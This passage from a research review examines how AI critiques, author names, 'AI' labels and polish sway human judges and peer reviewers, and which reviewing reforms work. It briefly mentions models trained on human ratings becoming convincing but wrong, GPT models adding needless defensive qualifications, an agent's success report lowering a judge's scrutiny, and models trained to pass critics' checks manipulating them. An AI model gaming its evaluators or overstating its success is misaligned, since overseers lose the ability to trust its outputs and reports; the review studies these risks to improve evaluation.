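When the AI's scores were genuine, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. But no group rescored the videos without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Another problem is that the researcher who set the reference scores had seen the AI's comments. The improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points when measured against scores based only on the experts' blind ratings.

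Effects can be much larger when people see the AI's findings before answering. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, studied how their company's staff reviewed AI-generated video ads. With the AI's findings on screen, reviewers said the product looked wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers who later saw the same ads with the findings hidden said so in 26% on average. One person who reviewed the ads both ways, two weeks apart, said so in 57% of scenes with the findings shown and 19% with them hidden.

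This could be over-reliance, or the AI could have pointed out real defects that people overlook. A separate test allows a rough estimate of how many scenes had defects. Of 120 scenes that people had labelled without seeing the AI's output, 29 had a defect. The AI flagged 47% of the scenes and was right about 46% of those, so it caught about 26 of the defects and wrongly flagged about a third of the sound scenes. In the main review, it flagged 70% of scenes. If it caught defects and wrongly flagged sound scenes at the same rates there, about 65% of the scenes had a defect, and the reviewers who saw its findings were much closer to that figure than those who didn't.

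If the AI raised more false alarms on the newer ads, many of the extra marks could be mistakes. Agarwaal and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the reviewers' acceptance was over-trust, because nobody had labelled those ads independently.

Other studies also differ on how much harm wrong advice does:

- *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites a study of mammograms in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. It recommends hiding the AI's verdict from people who audit its work.
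- *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns rulings that courts make when a defendant does not respond. Reviewers followed some wrong AI recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from the correct ones than they lost.
- Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, on questions where the model was unsure. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right and did not change significantly when it was wrong.

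The last result fits the idea that a single verdict does more harm than a choice between alternatives. But people got most of these questions wrong without help, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy as much.

### When the pull should be strongest

These findings support the inference that a critique should influence judges most when they see its verdict before forming their own view, and less when they commit to a score first or see evidence without a verdict. Judges who have already scored the output have something to compare the critic's verdict with, and so have at least one reason to question it.

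The evidence on verdicts is stronger because Jain and colleagues randomly varied what people saw. The evidence on order is mostly indirect. Reviewers who had already given a score usually changed it by one point or not at all when they saw other people's scores, and the ad reviewers who saw the AI's findings first gave very different answers from those who did not. But these studies involved different tasks and kinds of advice. Jain and colleagues also cite earlier research in which asking people for an initial decision reduced over-reliance.

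None of the trials described here randomly varied whether judges saw an AI critique before or after scoring the same output. A trial that did so could include true and false criticisms, with and without an overall verdict. The forecast would be wrong if judges accepted as many false criticisms when they scored first as when they saw the critique first.

Removing the verdict from a critique may not fully prevent anchoring, since a long list of faults suggests a low score even without stating one. In the trial by Wang and colleagues, four people read the same AI critique, which had no score, and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to draw a conclusion from, and their scores may have been closer together because the critique gave them the same useful information. Wang and colleagues still treat anchoring as an open problem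 for their method.

Asking judges whether a critique influenced them is not enough to establish whether it did. Most reviewers in the *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* survey said that the AI reviews had not changed their evaluation, but people may not notice that they have been anchored.

A suggested score may anchor the critic too. Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, gave older Llama and Falcon models a suggested score before asking them to review research papers. The models copied it in only 32% of cases, but the score still influenced both their own scores and how favourably they wrote about the paper. A developer who wants independent criticisms should therefore not tell the critic anyone else's score.

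Judges who commit first may resist correct criticism. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people gave an answer and then saw a different one from an AI. The more confident they had been, the less likely they were to switch, even after the analysis accounted for whether each answer was correct.

Whether the cost is worth paying depends on the critic's precision. Suppose judges who see the critique first accept 90% of correct criticisms and 50% of false ones, while judges who commit first accept 60% and 15%. These rates are invented, but they show the trade-off. The table gives the number of correct criticisms accepted minus the number of false ones accepted, for every 100 criticisms:

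| Critic's precision | Critique first | Judge commits first |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62 | 45 |
| 50% | 20 | 22.5 |
| 20% | −22 | 0 |

In this example, judges do better reading the critique first if the critic is precise, but if it is imprecise, committing to a verdict before reading the critique prevents a good deal of harm. A critic's precision tends to fall as the model under evaluation improves, so a developer may need to change the order even if the critic and judges stay the same.

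## How names, labels and polish change a verdict

Knowing which model wrote an output can shift a judge's score even before the judge reads any critique. A *source effect* is a change in judgment caused by a belief about who wrote something, while the content stays the same. To isolate one, researchers randomly split readers into groups, give each group the same text under a different author's name, and compare the verdicts. Comparing papers by famous and unknown authors can't isolate the effect, because famous authors may write better papers.

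### When a name is evidence

A source effect is not always a mistake. A single reading is a noisy guide to quality, and an author's record can add information. If a reader knows how good an author's work usually is, the best estimate of the quality of a new piece is roughly

estimate = *r* × score from reading + (1 − *r*) × the author's usual score

Here *r* is the reliability of a single reading. Suppose it is 0.34, the average for journal reviews, and a paper strikes a reviewer as a 5 out of 10. The best estimate of what the paper deserves is 5.7 if the author's papers usually deserve a 6, and 4.3 if they usually deserve a 4, so the same paper can get different scores depending on its author without any error of reasoning.

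But the record has to be accurate, and the name may have already inflated the earlier verdicts it rests on. *The cases for and against double-blind reviews* suggests a way to check. If well-known authors succeed only because their work is good, they should succeed just as often when reviewers can't see who they are.

An author's name is also poor evidence about anything the reader can check. A respected author may be less likely to have invented the data, but a mistake in a calculation is just as serious when a respected author makes it.

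In AI evaluation, even an accurate adjustment can hide a real improvement. Suppose a developer's old model produced outputs worth 4 on average and its new model produces outputs worth 6. Judges who apply the formula will give the new model an average of about 4.7. Each score is a sensible guess about one output, but together they hide two thirds of the improvement. It is better for judges to report what they find in the output and leave the developer to consider the model's record afterwards.

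### Published papers under invented names

In a notorious test of source effects in peer review, Peters and Ceci (1982) took twelve published papers by researchers at prestigious American departments, replaced the names and institutions with invented ones, and resubmitted each paper to the journal that had published it. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) recount in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* that only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions, which left nine papers to go through a full review. The journals rejected eight of the nine, often for serious methodological flaws.

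Armstrong (1982), in *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, asked 22 professors who had not heard of the study to predict its outcome. On average, they expected the journals to reject 42% of the reviewed papers, but the journals rejected 89%. They also expected nearly half of the rejections to be for adding nothing new. No paper was rejected for that reason, so the reviewers do not seem to have turned the papers down for being out of date.

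The experiment had no control group, because nobody resubmitted the papers under their original names. These journals normally accepted about 20% of submissions, and Armstrong points out that one acceptance in nine is not significantly lower than that. Presser (1982) stated the objection in the subtitle of *Reviewer reliability*: "Confusing random error with systematic error or bias".

However, 20% is too low a benchmark for papers that had already been accepted once. With an acceptance rate of 20%, a journal should accept a share of 0.2 + 0.8 × kappa of its published papers a second time. The result then depends on how consistent the journals were:

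| Assumed consistency of a journal's decisions | Published papers it would accept again | Chance of at most one acceptance in nine |
|---|---|---|
| Purely random | 20% | 44% |
| Like two average journal reviewers (kappa 0.17) | 34% | 14% |
| Like the two NeurIPS committees of 2014 (kappa 0.33) | 46% | 3% |

The names probably made a difference, but nine papers are too few to rule out chance.

It is also unclear what the reviewers were reacting to. The invented institutions had names such as "Northern Plains Center for Research", so reviewers may have distrusted an unfamiliar institution rather than looked down on a lesser university. Armstrong noticed that the one accepted paper carried the address of a real university, North Dakota, although another paper with that address was rejected. Armstrong still thought bias against unknown authors and institutions was the best explanation, and called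 for the study to be repeated at journals that hide authors' names. If those journals also rejected most of the papers, the cause would be chance.

### Reviewers who could see the authors

Tomkins and colleagues avoided the problem of a missing control group when they ran WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. Each of the 500 papers in their experiment went to some reviewers who could see the authors' names and affiliations and some who could not, usually two of each. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of author raised the odds of a favourable review from someone who could see the names, after adjusting for the scores of those who could not.

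| At least one author is | Odds of a favourable review multiplied by | Chance of a favourable review, if otherwise 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Famous in the field | 1.63 | 41% |
| At a top-50 university | 1.58 | 40% |
| At Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook | 2.10 | 47% |

The two groups of reviewers gave similar average scores, so names seem to have changed which papers got favourable reviews without making reviewers more generous overall.

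These figures may be too high, for two reasons. Reviewers first said which papers they would like to review, and those who saw names asked for about 20 papers instead of 25 and favored top universities and companies, so papers from those places may have gone to more sympathetic reviewers. The adjustment for quality is also weak. The scores of two reviewers who couldn't see the names had a correlation of only 0.38, so their average had a reliability of about 0.55. If famous authors do write better papers, such a noisy score captures only part of the difference, and the rest gets counted as an effect of the name. *The role of author identities in peer review* also mentions published concerns about the experiment's design and methods.

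Tomkins and colleagues describe an earlier trial of 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review*, in which authors from the best and worst institutions fared about the same whether or not reviewers knew who they were, while those in the middle did better when reviewers knew. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* compared the two systems on 530 conference submissions and found that visible names favoured papers with more senior coauthors. But only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under both systems, and part of that difference was ordinary noise. For any single author, the choice of reviewers may affect the verdict more than the name does.

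### A laureate and a novice

The clearest evidence comes from a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a young researcher. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) worked with the journal to send the paper to reviewers with only Smith's name, only Inoua's name, or no name.

Three groups of reviewers received the same invitation, which named no author, so the name could not affect who agreed to review. They saw it only on the manuscript:

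| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 23% |
| None | 110 | 48% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65% |

The laureate's name more than halved the rejection rate, and the novice's name raised it by about a third. Nonresponse is unlikely to explain the gap, because similar shares of invited reviewers sent a report (15% in the first group and 14% in the last).

Two other groups saw a name in the invitation itself. According to *Association Between Author Prominence and Peer Reviewers' Willingness to Review*, a summary of the same experiment, 38.5% of those who replied agreed to review Smith's paper and 28.5% agreed to review Inoua's. A prominent author's paper therefore attracts more willing reviewers before anyone has read it.

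A gap of 42 percentage points is hard to justify when reviewers have the whole paper in front of them, even if they could reasonably treat a Nobel prize as evidence about the parts that are hard to check. The reviewers who saw only Inoua's name also drew the wrong conclusion from it, since a laureate had co-written the paper. The experiment used a single paper, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. Fame may also not explain the whole gap, because reviewers may have guessed each author's origin from the name.

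A much larger experiment found that an author's affiliation had almost no effect on ratings. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate an abstract. They varied only whether the author was at a prestigious American university, a less prestigious American one, or a less prestigious one abroad. On a scale from 4 to 20, any average difference was probably smaller than 0.3 points.

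The two results are compatible if stronger cues have larger effects, because a university's name reveals much less about an author than a Nobel prize does. The ratings in Nielsen and colleagues' study also had no consequences, and they accept that status could matter more in real decisions. They cite a study of 13,000 abstracts submitted to the American Heart Association, in which reviewers who could see who the authors were favoured prestigious American institutions. The effect on judges of AI outputs may fall between the two results, because their verdicts have consequences but a model's name may mean little to them.

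### Good news and good English

A paper's reported result can also influence its reviewers. Emerson and colleagues (2010) invented a trial of antibiotics for surgical patients and wrote it up twice. One version reported that one treatment worked better, and the other reported no difference. The rest of the text was the same, including five planted errors. Of the 210 reviewers, those who read the positive version found 0.41 errors on average, compared with 0.85 for those who read the other. As EASE notes, reviewers of the positive version also gave the identical methods section a higher score.

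Reviewers also recommended the positive version more often. Science News' *Journal bias* reports recommendation rates of 98% against 71% at one journal, and 97% against 90% at another, where the difference was not statistically significant. An editor might defend that preference because a treatment that works is more useful to readers, but this would not justify the differences in methods scores or missed errors. Reviewers may have looked for an explanation when the result was disappointing, or stopped looking when it was pleasing. Either way, the number of errors they found depended on the paper's result, which was unrelated to the errors.

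The two papers reported different results, so this is not strictly a source effect, but it still suggests a risk for AI evaluation. An AI agent that has written a program usually reports how the work went, and a judge who reads that every test passed may check the code less carefully than one who reads that two tests failed. This is an inference from the surgical paper, and it would be easy to test by attaching different reports to the same code.

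Science News also describes an older Scandinavian study in which reviewers read a paper either in English or in their own language. They rated the English version higher and more often missed its planted errors. The prestige of English may explain this, but errors are also harder to spot in a second language, so the study can't show that prestige was the cause.

### The label "AI"

A critique labeled "AI-written" may get less credit than the same critique without the label. In *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*, Livaudais and Iourovitski had 73 people rate reviews written by humans, AI models, or both together. They told half the raters that AI might have been involved. Those raters gave an average score of 3.0 out of 5, compared with 3.7 from the rest.

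The raters were 39% accurate at recognising AI-written reviews, so the warning probably led them to give human reviewers less credit too. The warning may not have been the only cause, because the researchers also asked the warned raters to detect AI reviews, and people looking for signs of a machine may read more critically. The experiment took place in 2024 with models that are now very old, and both researchers worked for the company behind one of the tools.

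Distrusting every criticism equally does not help a judge tell true criticisms from false ones, just as Clara would have gained nothing by rejecting half the criticisms at random. When the critic is good, the label improves verdicts only if most of the criticisms it leads the judge to reject are false.

People can rate reviews highly even when they know an AI wrote them. At AAAI-26, every AI review carried a clear label, and authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on several criteria. Nobody rated the same reviews without the label, so the label might still have lowered their scores.

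Labels can also affect how people treat an output. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) cites German experiments in which people rated identical thesis texts higher when they were labelled as human-written, even if the label was false. In their own trial, Hazra and colleagues asked researchers to edit abstracts to make them good enough for a conference. Some abstracts came from people and some from an AI model, and only half the editors knew which they had.

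Editors who didn't know the source of the abstracts changed the human-written ones more than the AI-written ones, partly because they found the AI-written ones easier to read. The difference disappeared among editors who knew the source, mainly because they made fewer changes to the human-written abstracts. The label seems to have raised confidence in human writing more than it lowered confidence in AI writing. Other researchers then accepted or rejected the edited abstracts without knowing the source, and the source made no difference to their decisions.

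None of these experiments showed judges the same output under the names of two models. A famous model's reputation should raise judges' trust, but knowing that the output came from a machine may lower it. Either effect could be stronger when a judge compares a model's work with a person's. When every output comes from a model, the names differ only in reputation, so a well-known model should have an advantage over an obscure one.

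### What impresses an AI critic

AI critics also respond to wording, though not always to the same wording as people. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to revise 77 paragraphs from pre-ChatGPT computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. Recent OpenAI models often added qualifications that the paragraph gave no reason to add, such as saying that the results do not by themselves establish some conclusion. In paragraphs that analysed results, GPT-6 Astra added the most, with 1.3 per 100 words compared with 0.04 in the originals. None of the models did this when asked only to polish the text.

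Some of the caution was justified. Two doctoral students compared GPT-6 Astra's revisions with the full papers and found that the claims it had withdrawn entirely were mostly overstated. But most of the qualifications it added were of no use to a careful reader.

AI reviewers gave higher scores to revisions that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns, and the scores fell when the researchers removed only the qualifications. In a small test, human readers found the same revisions harder to read and thought the writers sounded less certain.

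Training a model to satisfy an AI critic might therefore make its outputs needlessly cautious, while Wen and colleagues found that training on human ratings can make them convincing but wrong. The effect of the AI critic is speculative, because Liao and colleagues studied how models revise text, not how they change in training. Still, it suggests that adding an AI critic may replace one stylistic bias with another.

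Baumann and colleagues found that cosmetic rewriting by a language model can also raise the scores that AI reviewers give a paper, without improving the science. AI reviewers may prefer text that reads like their own, or the rewritten papers may have been clearer. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare equally clear rewrites by people and by several models.

AI reviewers may also favour famous affiliations, because they learn from human writing, which often praises famous institutions. Neither study tested this, but a developer could easily do so by changing the affiliation at the top of a document and rerunning the critic several times. Unlike a human reviewer, a new session of a model has no memory of the first version. If the affiliation changes the critic's comments, the developer can delete it from what the critic reads.

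### What hiding the model's name should change

These experiments lead to a forecast, which is again an inference: **hiding model names will remove one cause of biased verdicts, but judges will still respond to style.** The main cues should behave as follows:

| What the judge notices | Likely effect on trust | Does hiding names and labels remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| A well-known model wrote the output | Raises it | Yes, unless the judge recognises the model |
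| A machine wrote the critique | Often lowers it | Yes, unless the judge guesses |
| The prose is fluent and confident | Raises it | No |
| The output reports a success | Raises it | No |

Hiding a name works only if readers can't guess it. Tomkins and colleagues cite research in which software identified who wrote 40–50% of anonymous papers, and 80% when the author had at least 100 earlier publications. A popular model produces far more text than any scientist, and a judge who reads hundreds of its outputs may learn to recognise its style. But the raters studied by Livaudais and Iourovitski could not even reliably tell whether a machine had written a review.

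A model's style can sway judges even when they don't recognise the model. In the experiment by Goldberg and colleagues, experienced reviewers preferred padded reviews without seeing a famous name attached. Confident wording can also sway judges who don't know its source, so a model that writes more persuasively than its rivals will keep that advantage in a blind comparison. Blinding could even make style count for more, because it leaves the judge with fewer other cues.

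To test the forecast, researchers could show judges the same outputs under a famous model's name, an unknown model's name, or no name, with a plain and a polished version of each. Some of the outputs should contain planted errors. The forecast would be wrong if hiding the name made no difference, or if hiding it also removed the polished version's advantage. Counting the errors judges find would be more informative than comparing their scores, because a famous name might be a reasonable basis for guessing that quality is higher, but it can't justify missing more of the same errors.

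Hiding the source of a critique can deprive the judge of useful evidence. A judge who knows that a machine wrote the critique, and that AI critics check numbers well but often misjudge a field's norms, can weigh its objections accordingly. The judge needs to know both, because the label "AI" alone doesn't show which criticisms to doubt.

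## Which changes to reviewing have improved it

Besides hiding authors' names, journals and conferences have tried training reviewers, giving them checklists, revealing reviewers' identities and adding statisticians. The best trials made the change for a randomly chosen half of the reviewers or papers. These trials also help explain why reviewers miss so much.

The trials measure three outcomes. Some measure the quality of the review, usually by having editors or researchers rate it. Others measure the quality of the revised paper, and a few count the errors that reviewers find. A change can improve one outcome without improving the others. For example, a reviewer may write a clearer report without finding more errors, or find an error that the author refuses to fix. People who evaluate AI models care most about whether the verdict was right, which trials of peer review rarely measure.

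### Statisticians, checklists and names

In *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016) analysed 22 randomised trials at medical journals, which made 25 comparisons between a change and the usual process. The trials used different rating scales, so the researchers converted the results into *standardised differences*:

standardised difference = (average score with the change − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

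If papers' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a standardised difference of 0.58 means a gain of 5.8 points. Assuming that scores follow a bell curve, the last column of the table converts each difference into the chance that a random paper or review from the changed process scores higher than one from the usual process. A change with no effect would give 50%.

| Change | What the trials rated | Standardised difference (95% confidence interval) | Chance of a higher score |
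|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a statistical reviewer | Final paper | 0.58 (0.19 to 0.98) | 66% |
| Giving reviewers a reporting checklist | Final paper | 0.19 (−0.22 to 0.61) | 55% |
| Revealing reviewers' names | Review | 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24) | 54% |
| Hiding authors' names | Review | 0.12 (−0.12 to 0.36) | 53% |

Adding a statistician had the largest effect, but the evidence comes from two trials by one team at one Spanish journal, with 105 papers in total. The ratings measured how fully and clearly a paper described the research, not how good the research was. Adding a statistician was compared with the journal's usual process, so some of the gain may have come from having an extra reader of any kind.

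The checklist result is inconclusive. Its confidence interval runs from a slight harm to a gain as large as the statistician's.

Revealing reviewers' names and hiding authors' names had almost the same estimated effect on reviews. Only the effect of revealing reviewers' names is statistically significant, because results varied less across those trials.

Reviewers who knew that others would see their names also recommended rejection less often. Their odds of recommending it were 44% lower, so if half of anonymous reviewers would recommend rejecting a paper, about 36% of named reviewers would. Named reviewers may have been fairer, or afraid to offend the author. The trials don't show which, because none of them measured whether the rejected papers deserved rejection.

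Hiding authors' names had no clear effect on rejection rates, but Bruce and colleagues warn against concluding that it is useless. Hiding names is meant to make reviews fairer. If it helps unknown authors as much as it hurts famous ones, many verdicts could change without changing the overall rejection rate.

All of these results are fragile. Only seven of the 22 trials had appeared since 2004, and several lost a large share of their participants. One trial, which gave reviewers copies of editors' ratings of their reviews, randomised 150 reviewers but analysed only 22. When that many people leave, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

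### Training that faded

Training should help if reviewers miss errors because nobody has taught them what to look for. Schroter and colleagues tested this at the *BMJ* by giving some reviewers a workshop and others a home-study package. The material covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial.

The two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 of the nine major errors in the next paper, and the control group found 2.13. Reviews by the self-taught group also scored 0.29 points higher on a five-point quality scale, a difference too small to matter to an editor.

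Six months later, the training no longer had a clear benefit. Reviewers as a whole found 3.0 of the nine errors in the third paper, about as many as the trained groups had found in the second, so the untrained reviewers seem to have caught up. They may have learned from practice, the third paper's errors may have been easier to find, or the weaker reviewers may have left the study.

Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. In the two trained groups, 92% and 84% did so, compared with 76% of the control group. Every paper in the trial had nine major errors. Without sound papers for comparison, the trial can't show whether training made reviewers more accurate or just harsher.

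Hesselberg, Dalsbø and colleagues (2023) later reviewed ten randomised trials in *Reviewer training for improving grant and journal peer review* and also concluded that training reviewers may lead to little or no improvement.

Training with a narrower aim may work better. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, had 75 public health professors score short descriptions of grant proposals on the NIH scale. Those who watched a brief video about the scale agreed with each other more, and their scores more often matched the scale's definitions. This addresses the disagreement over scoring that Pier and colleagues found among NIH reviewers. But scoring a short description is much easier than finding a hidden flaw in a full proposal.

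### Novices with a list of questions

Giving reviewers a much smaller task produced the largest gain in errors found. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, recruited 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial. After a short online course, each had up to 30 minutes to check one manuscript with a tool called COBPeer.

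The tool had questions on nine aspects of the manuscript. Eight came from CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials, and included how the researchers had assigned patients to treatments and what harms had occurred. The ninth was whether the main outcome in the manuscript matched the one registered in advance, because researchers can make a failed trial look successful by switching outcomes.

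Chauvin and colleagues compared the novices' answers with reports by the journals' own reviewers on the same manuscripts. Pairs of experienced specialists decided what the right answers were. In the table, *specificity* is the share of sound items that a reviewer does not flag.

| | Novices with the tool | Usual reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reporting: detection rate | 86% | 20% |
| Incomplete reporting: specificity | 61% | 77% |
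| Switched outcomes: detection rate | 61% | 11% |
| Switched outcomes: specificity | 77% | 98% |

The novices found far more of the real problems than the usual reviewers did, and their complaints were more often correct, but they also raised nearly twice as many false alarms (241 compared with 131). Over all nine aspects, the novices flagged 593 items and were right about 352 of them, a precision of 59%. The usual reviewers flagged 211 and were right about 80, or 38%.

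The usual reviewers flagged 19% of the badly reported items and 20% of the well-reported ones, so their complaints didn't help tell the two apart. But nobody had asked them to check these particular items, whereas checking them was the novices' only task. The study suggests that reviewers miss this kind of problem mainly because they aren't looking for it, since less experienced people found it easily once they had a list of questions. It wasn't a randomised trial, and it doesn't show that novices are better reviewers.

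The wording of the question also mattered a lot. The novices had a detection rate of 89% and a specificity of 95% when judging whether a manuscript reported the trial's registration. On harms, they flagged 113 of the 119 manuscripts, including 44 of the 48 that the specialists considered adequate. The tool counted an item as incomplete if any required detail was missing, whereas the specialists objected only if the gap would seriously hinder someone using the results. Many of the false alarms may therefore have been correct but trivial, a common complaint about AI critics too.

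False alarms would be a bigger problem if fewer items were faulty. The specialists found fault with 39% of the items in this study. If only 10% had been faulty, and the novices' detection rate and specificity had stayed the same, the novices would have made about 8 correct complaints and 33 false ones for every 100 items.

### Reminders and structured forms

Simply asking reviewers to check the same sort of items doesn't seem to be enough. Two randomised trials, CONSORT-PR and SPIRIT-PR, tested this at seven medical journals. Reviewers in one group received an email asking them to check whether the manuscript adequately reported ten important items. The researchers then counted how many of those items the published articles reported adequately:

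| Trial | Published articles | With the reminder | Without it | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-PR (trial results) | 243 | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| SPIRIT-PR (trial plans) | 178 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |

The reminders are unlikely to have produced a gain of more than about eight percentage points in either trial. Reviewers can ignore an email more easily than a form that requires an answer to each question, which may explain why the reminders did less than COBPeer. But COBPeer measured the problems that reviewers found, while the reminder trials measured what was still missing after authors had revised their papers. Some reviewers in the reminder trials may have reported problems that the authors never fixed.

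A form at least gets reviewers to address more topics. *Structured peer review* (Malički and Mehmani, 2024) studied a pilot in which the publisher Elsevier asked reviewers nine questions about topics such as methods, statistics and conclusions. Of 214 reviewers, 92% answered every question, although they didn't have to. About half also submitted a traditional report, and those reports typically covered only four of the nine topics.

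In a pilot where reviewers used a form, two reviewers of the same manuscript made the same recommendation 41% of the time, compared with 31% at the same journals in earlier years. The pilot had no randomised control group, and higher agreement doesn't show that the recommendations were better.

Reviewers still disagreed on many of the individual questions. They at least partly agreed on whether the text needed restructuring for 72% of the manuscripts, but on the statistics for only 52%. The statistics question asked whether the analyses, controls, sampling and reporting were all appropriate and well described. Although it covered a single topic, it was so broad that two reviewers could easily answer it differently because they were thinking of different parts of it.

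More structure isn't always associated with better results either. *The ability of different peer review procedures to flag problematic publications* compared retraction rates under different review procedures. Retractions were more common when reviewers had a list of guiding questions than when they had a strict form or no guidance. The difference varied a lot between fields, and journals that choose different forms differ in other ways too, so this doesn't show that guiding questions do harm.

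### AI feedback on 18,946 reviews

The largest trial of a change to reviewing took place at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a system that criticised the reviews rather than the papers (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). It checked reviews for vague comments, questions that the paper already answered, and rude remarks, then sent the reviewer private, optional suggestions.

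In this system, two copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5, now a very old model, each read the paper and the review and drafted suggestions. Further calls to the model merged the two lists, removed mistaken or petty suggestions, and formatted the rest. Automated tests then blocked feedback that, for example, merely restated the review. Each review took about a minute and cost about 50 cents.

The researchers randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for feedback, and 18,946 received it. Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of feedback because it leaves out the selected reviews that received none. Those were mostly left alone because they were already good. Even if reviewers updated none of them, the rate for all selected reviews would be 22.4%, more than double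 the control group's.

Two researchers compared 100 of the updated reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the updated version 89% of the time. This figure needs more caution because the researchers drew the pairs only from reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, and most reviewers who received feedback changed nothing. In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, the conference's own summary of the trial, Zou and Thakkar give the 89% without mentioning this selection.

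Updated reviews also grew by an average of 80 words. Goldberg and colleagues found that reviewers give higher ratings to reviews padded with useless text, so the extra length may explain part of the preference. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the padded reviews grew by almost 500 words and won only 64% of comparisons.

The trial didn't measure whether the reviews became more correct. The system was instructed to improve a reviewer's existing points and not to add new ones, so it wasn't designed to find errors the reviewer had missed. In one example, a reviewer complained that a paper about images covered only classification. The system suggested two questions about extending the method to other tasks, and the reviewer pasted them in word for word. The comment became more specific, but nothing suggests the reviewer had examined the paper any further.

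Another reviewer asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system corrected a misunderstanding by pointing out that the paper already had results for one Llama model, and the reviewer asked about a newer one instead. Such corrections were rare, largely because the system had to be certain of the mistake and quote the passage that proved it.

Feedback had little effect on decisions. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Kim and colleagues similarly found that letting reviewers use AI for limited help at ICML 2026 made reviews slightly longer but barely changed their scores.

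Reviewers were lukewarm about the feedback. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 of them. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, they rated the feedback 4.5 for relevance and 3.9 for constructiveness. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise, and one who revised said the changes affected the language but "not my decisions". The sample isn't representative, since 57% of these reviewers had revised their reviews, about twice the rate in the trial.

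For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS planned a newer experiment that gives reviewers more direct help. For each paper, each participating reviewer is assigned to one of three conditions: no AI, a chat with a language model, or a chat with more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Area chairs could favour longer reviews, so including some papers with planted errors would help.

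ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) describes an experimental review assistant that the organisers encouraged reviewers of computational linguistics papers to try in March.

AI can also write the whole review. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with unusually good reviews by well-paid experts and found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. They also cite a comparison of 119 articles in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. A better review doesn't guarantee a better decision, because an editor still has to use it well.

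### Six changes for AI evaluation

The table grades six changes a developer could make to critique-assisted evaluation. None has strong support, because applying results from peer review or fact-checking to this setting is an inference. The last column lists what the trials described here have not tested, though other trials may have.

| Change | Evidence | Untested in these trials |
|---|---|---|
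| Critics quote the evidence for each criticism | Moderate: a randomised fact-checking trial | Whether it helps judges of long outputs |
| Several specialist critics | Moderate: two small journal trials and tests with planted errors | Whether verdicts improve |
| Hidden model names | Moderate: randomised experiments with authors' names | Whether model names sway judges |
| Narrow questions for the judge | Mixed: COBPeer found more problems, but reminders did not help | Whether verdicts on AI outputs improve |
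| Judgment before critique | Weak: mostly indirect | Both orders with the same AI critiques |
| Feedback to judges | Weak: short-lived or no effect on reviewers | Telling judges which flaws they missed |

Quoted evidence comes first because Jain and colleagues tested it on people using AI to reach a verdict, and it helped the less practised ones without causing over-reliance. The ICLR system shows a possible drawback. A critic that has to quote evidence will raise fewer objections, and some of those it drops may be correct. It also can't quote something missing from an output, so criticisms about omissions need a different rule, such as requiring the critic to say where it looked.

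A developer could use specialist critics, with one checking calculations, another comparing claims with their sources, and a third looking for contradictions. Their mistakes should also be less alike than those of three identical copies. The multi-stage system in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* found more planted flaws than a single request did, but it could also run code and search the web, so specialisation may not explain the whole difference.

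*Beyond Imitation* (Clanuwat, 2026) likewise attributes better detection of planted contradictions to both the choice of model and the design of the system, which studies the manuscript in detail before writing a review. Authors can still manipulate such systems, which is a serious weakness in a critic that checks the work of a model trained to pass its checks.

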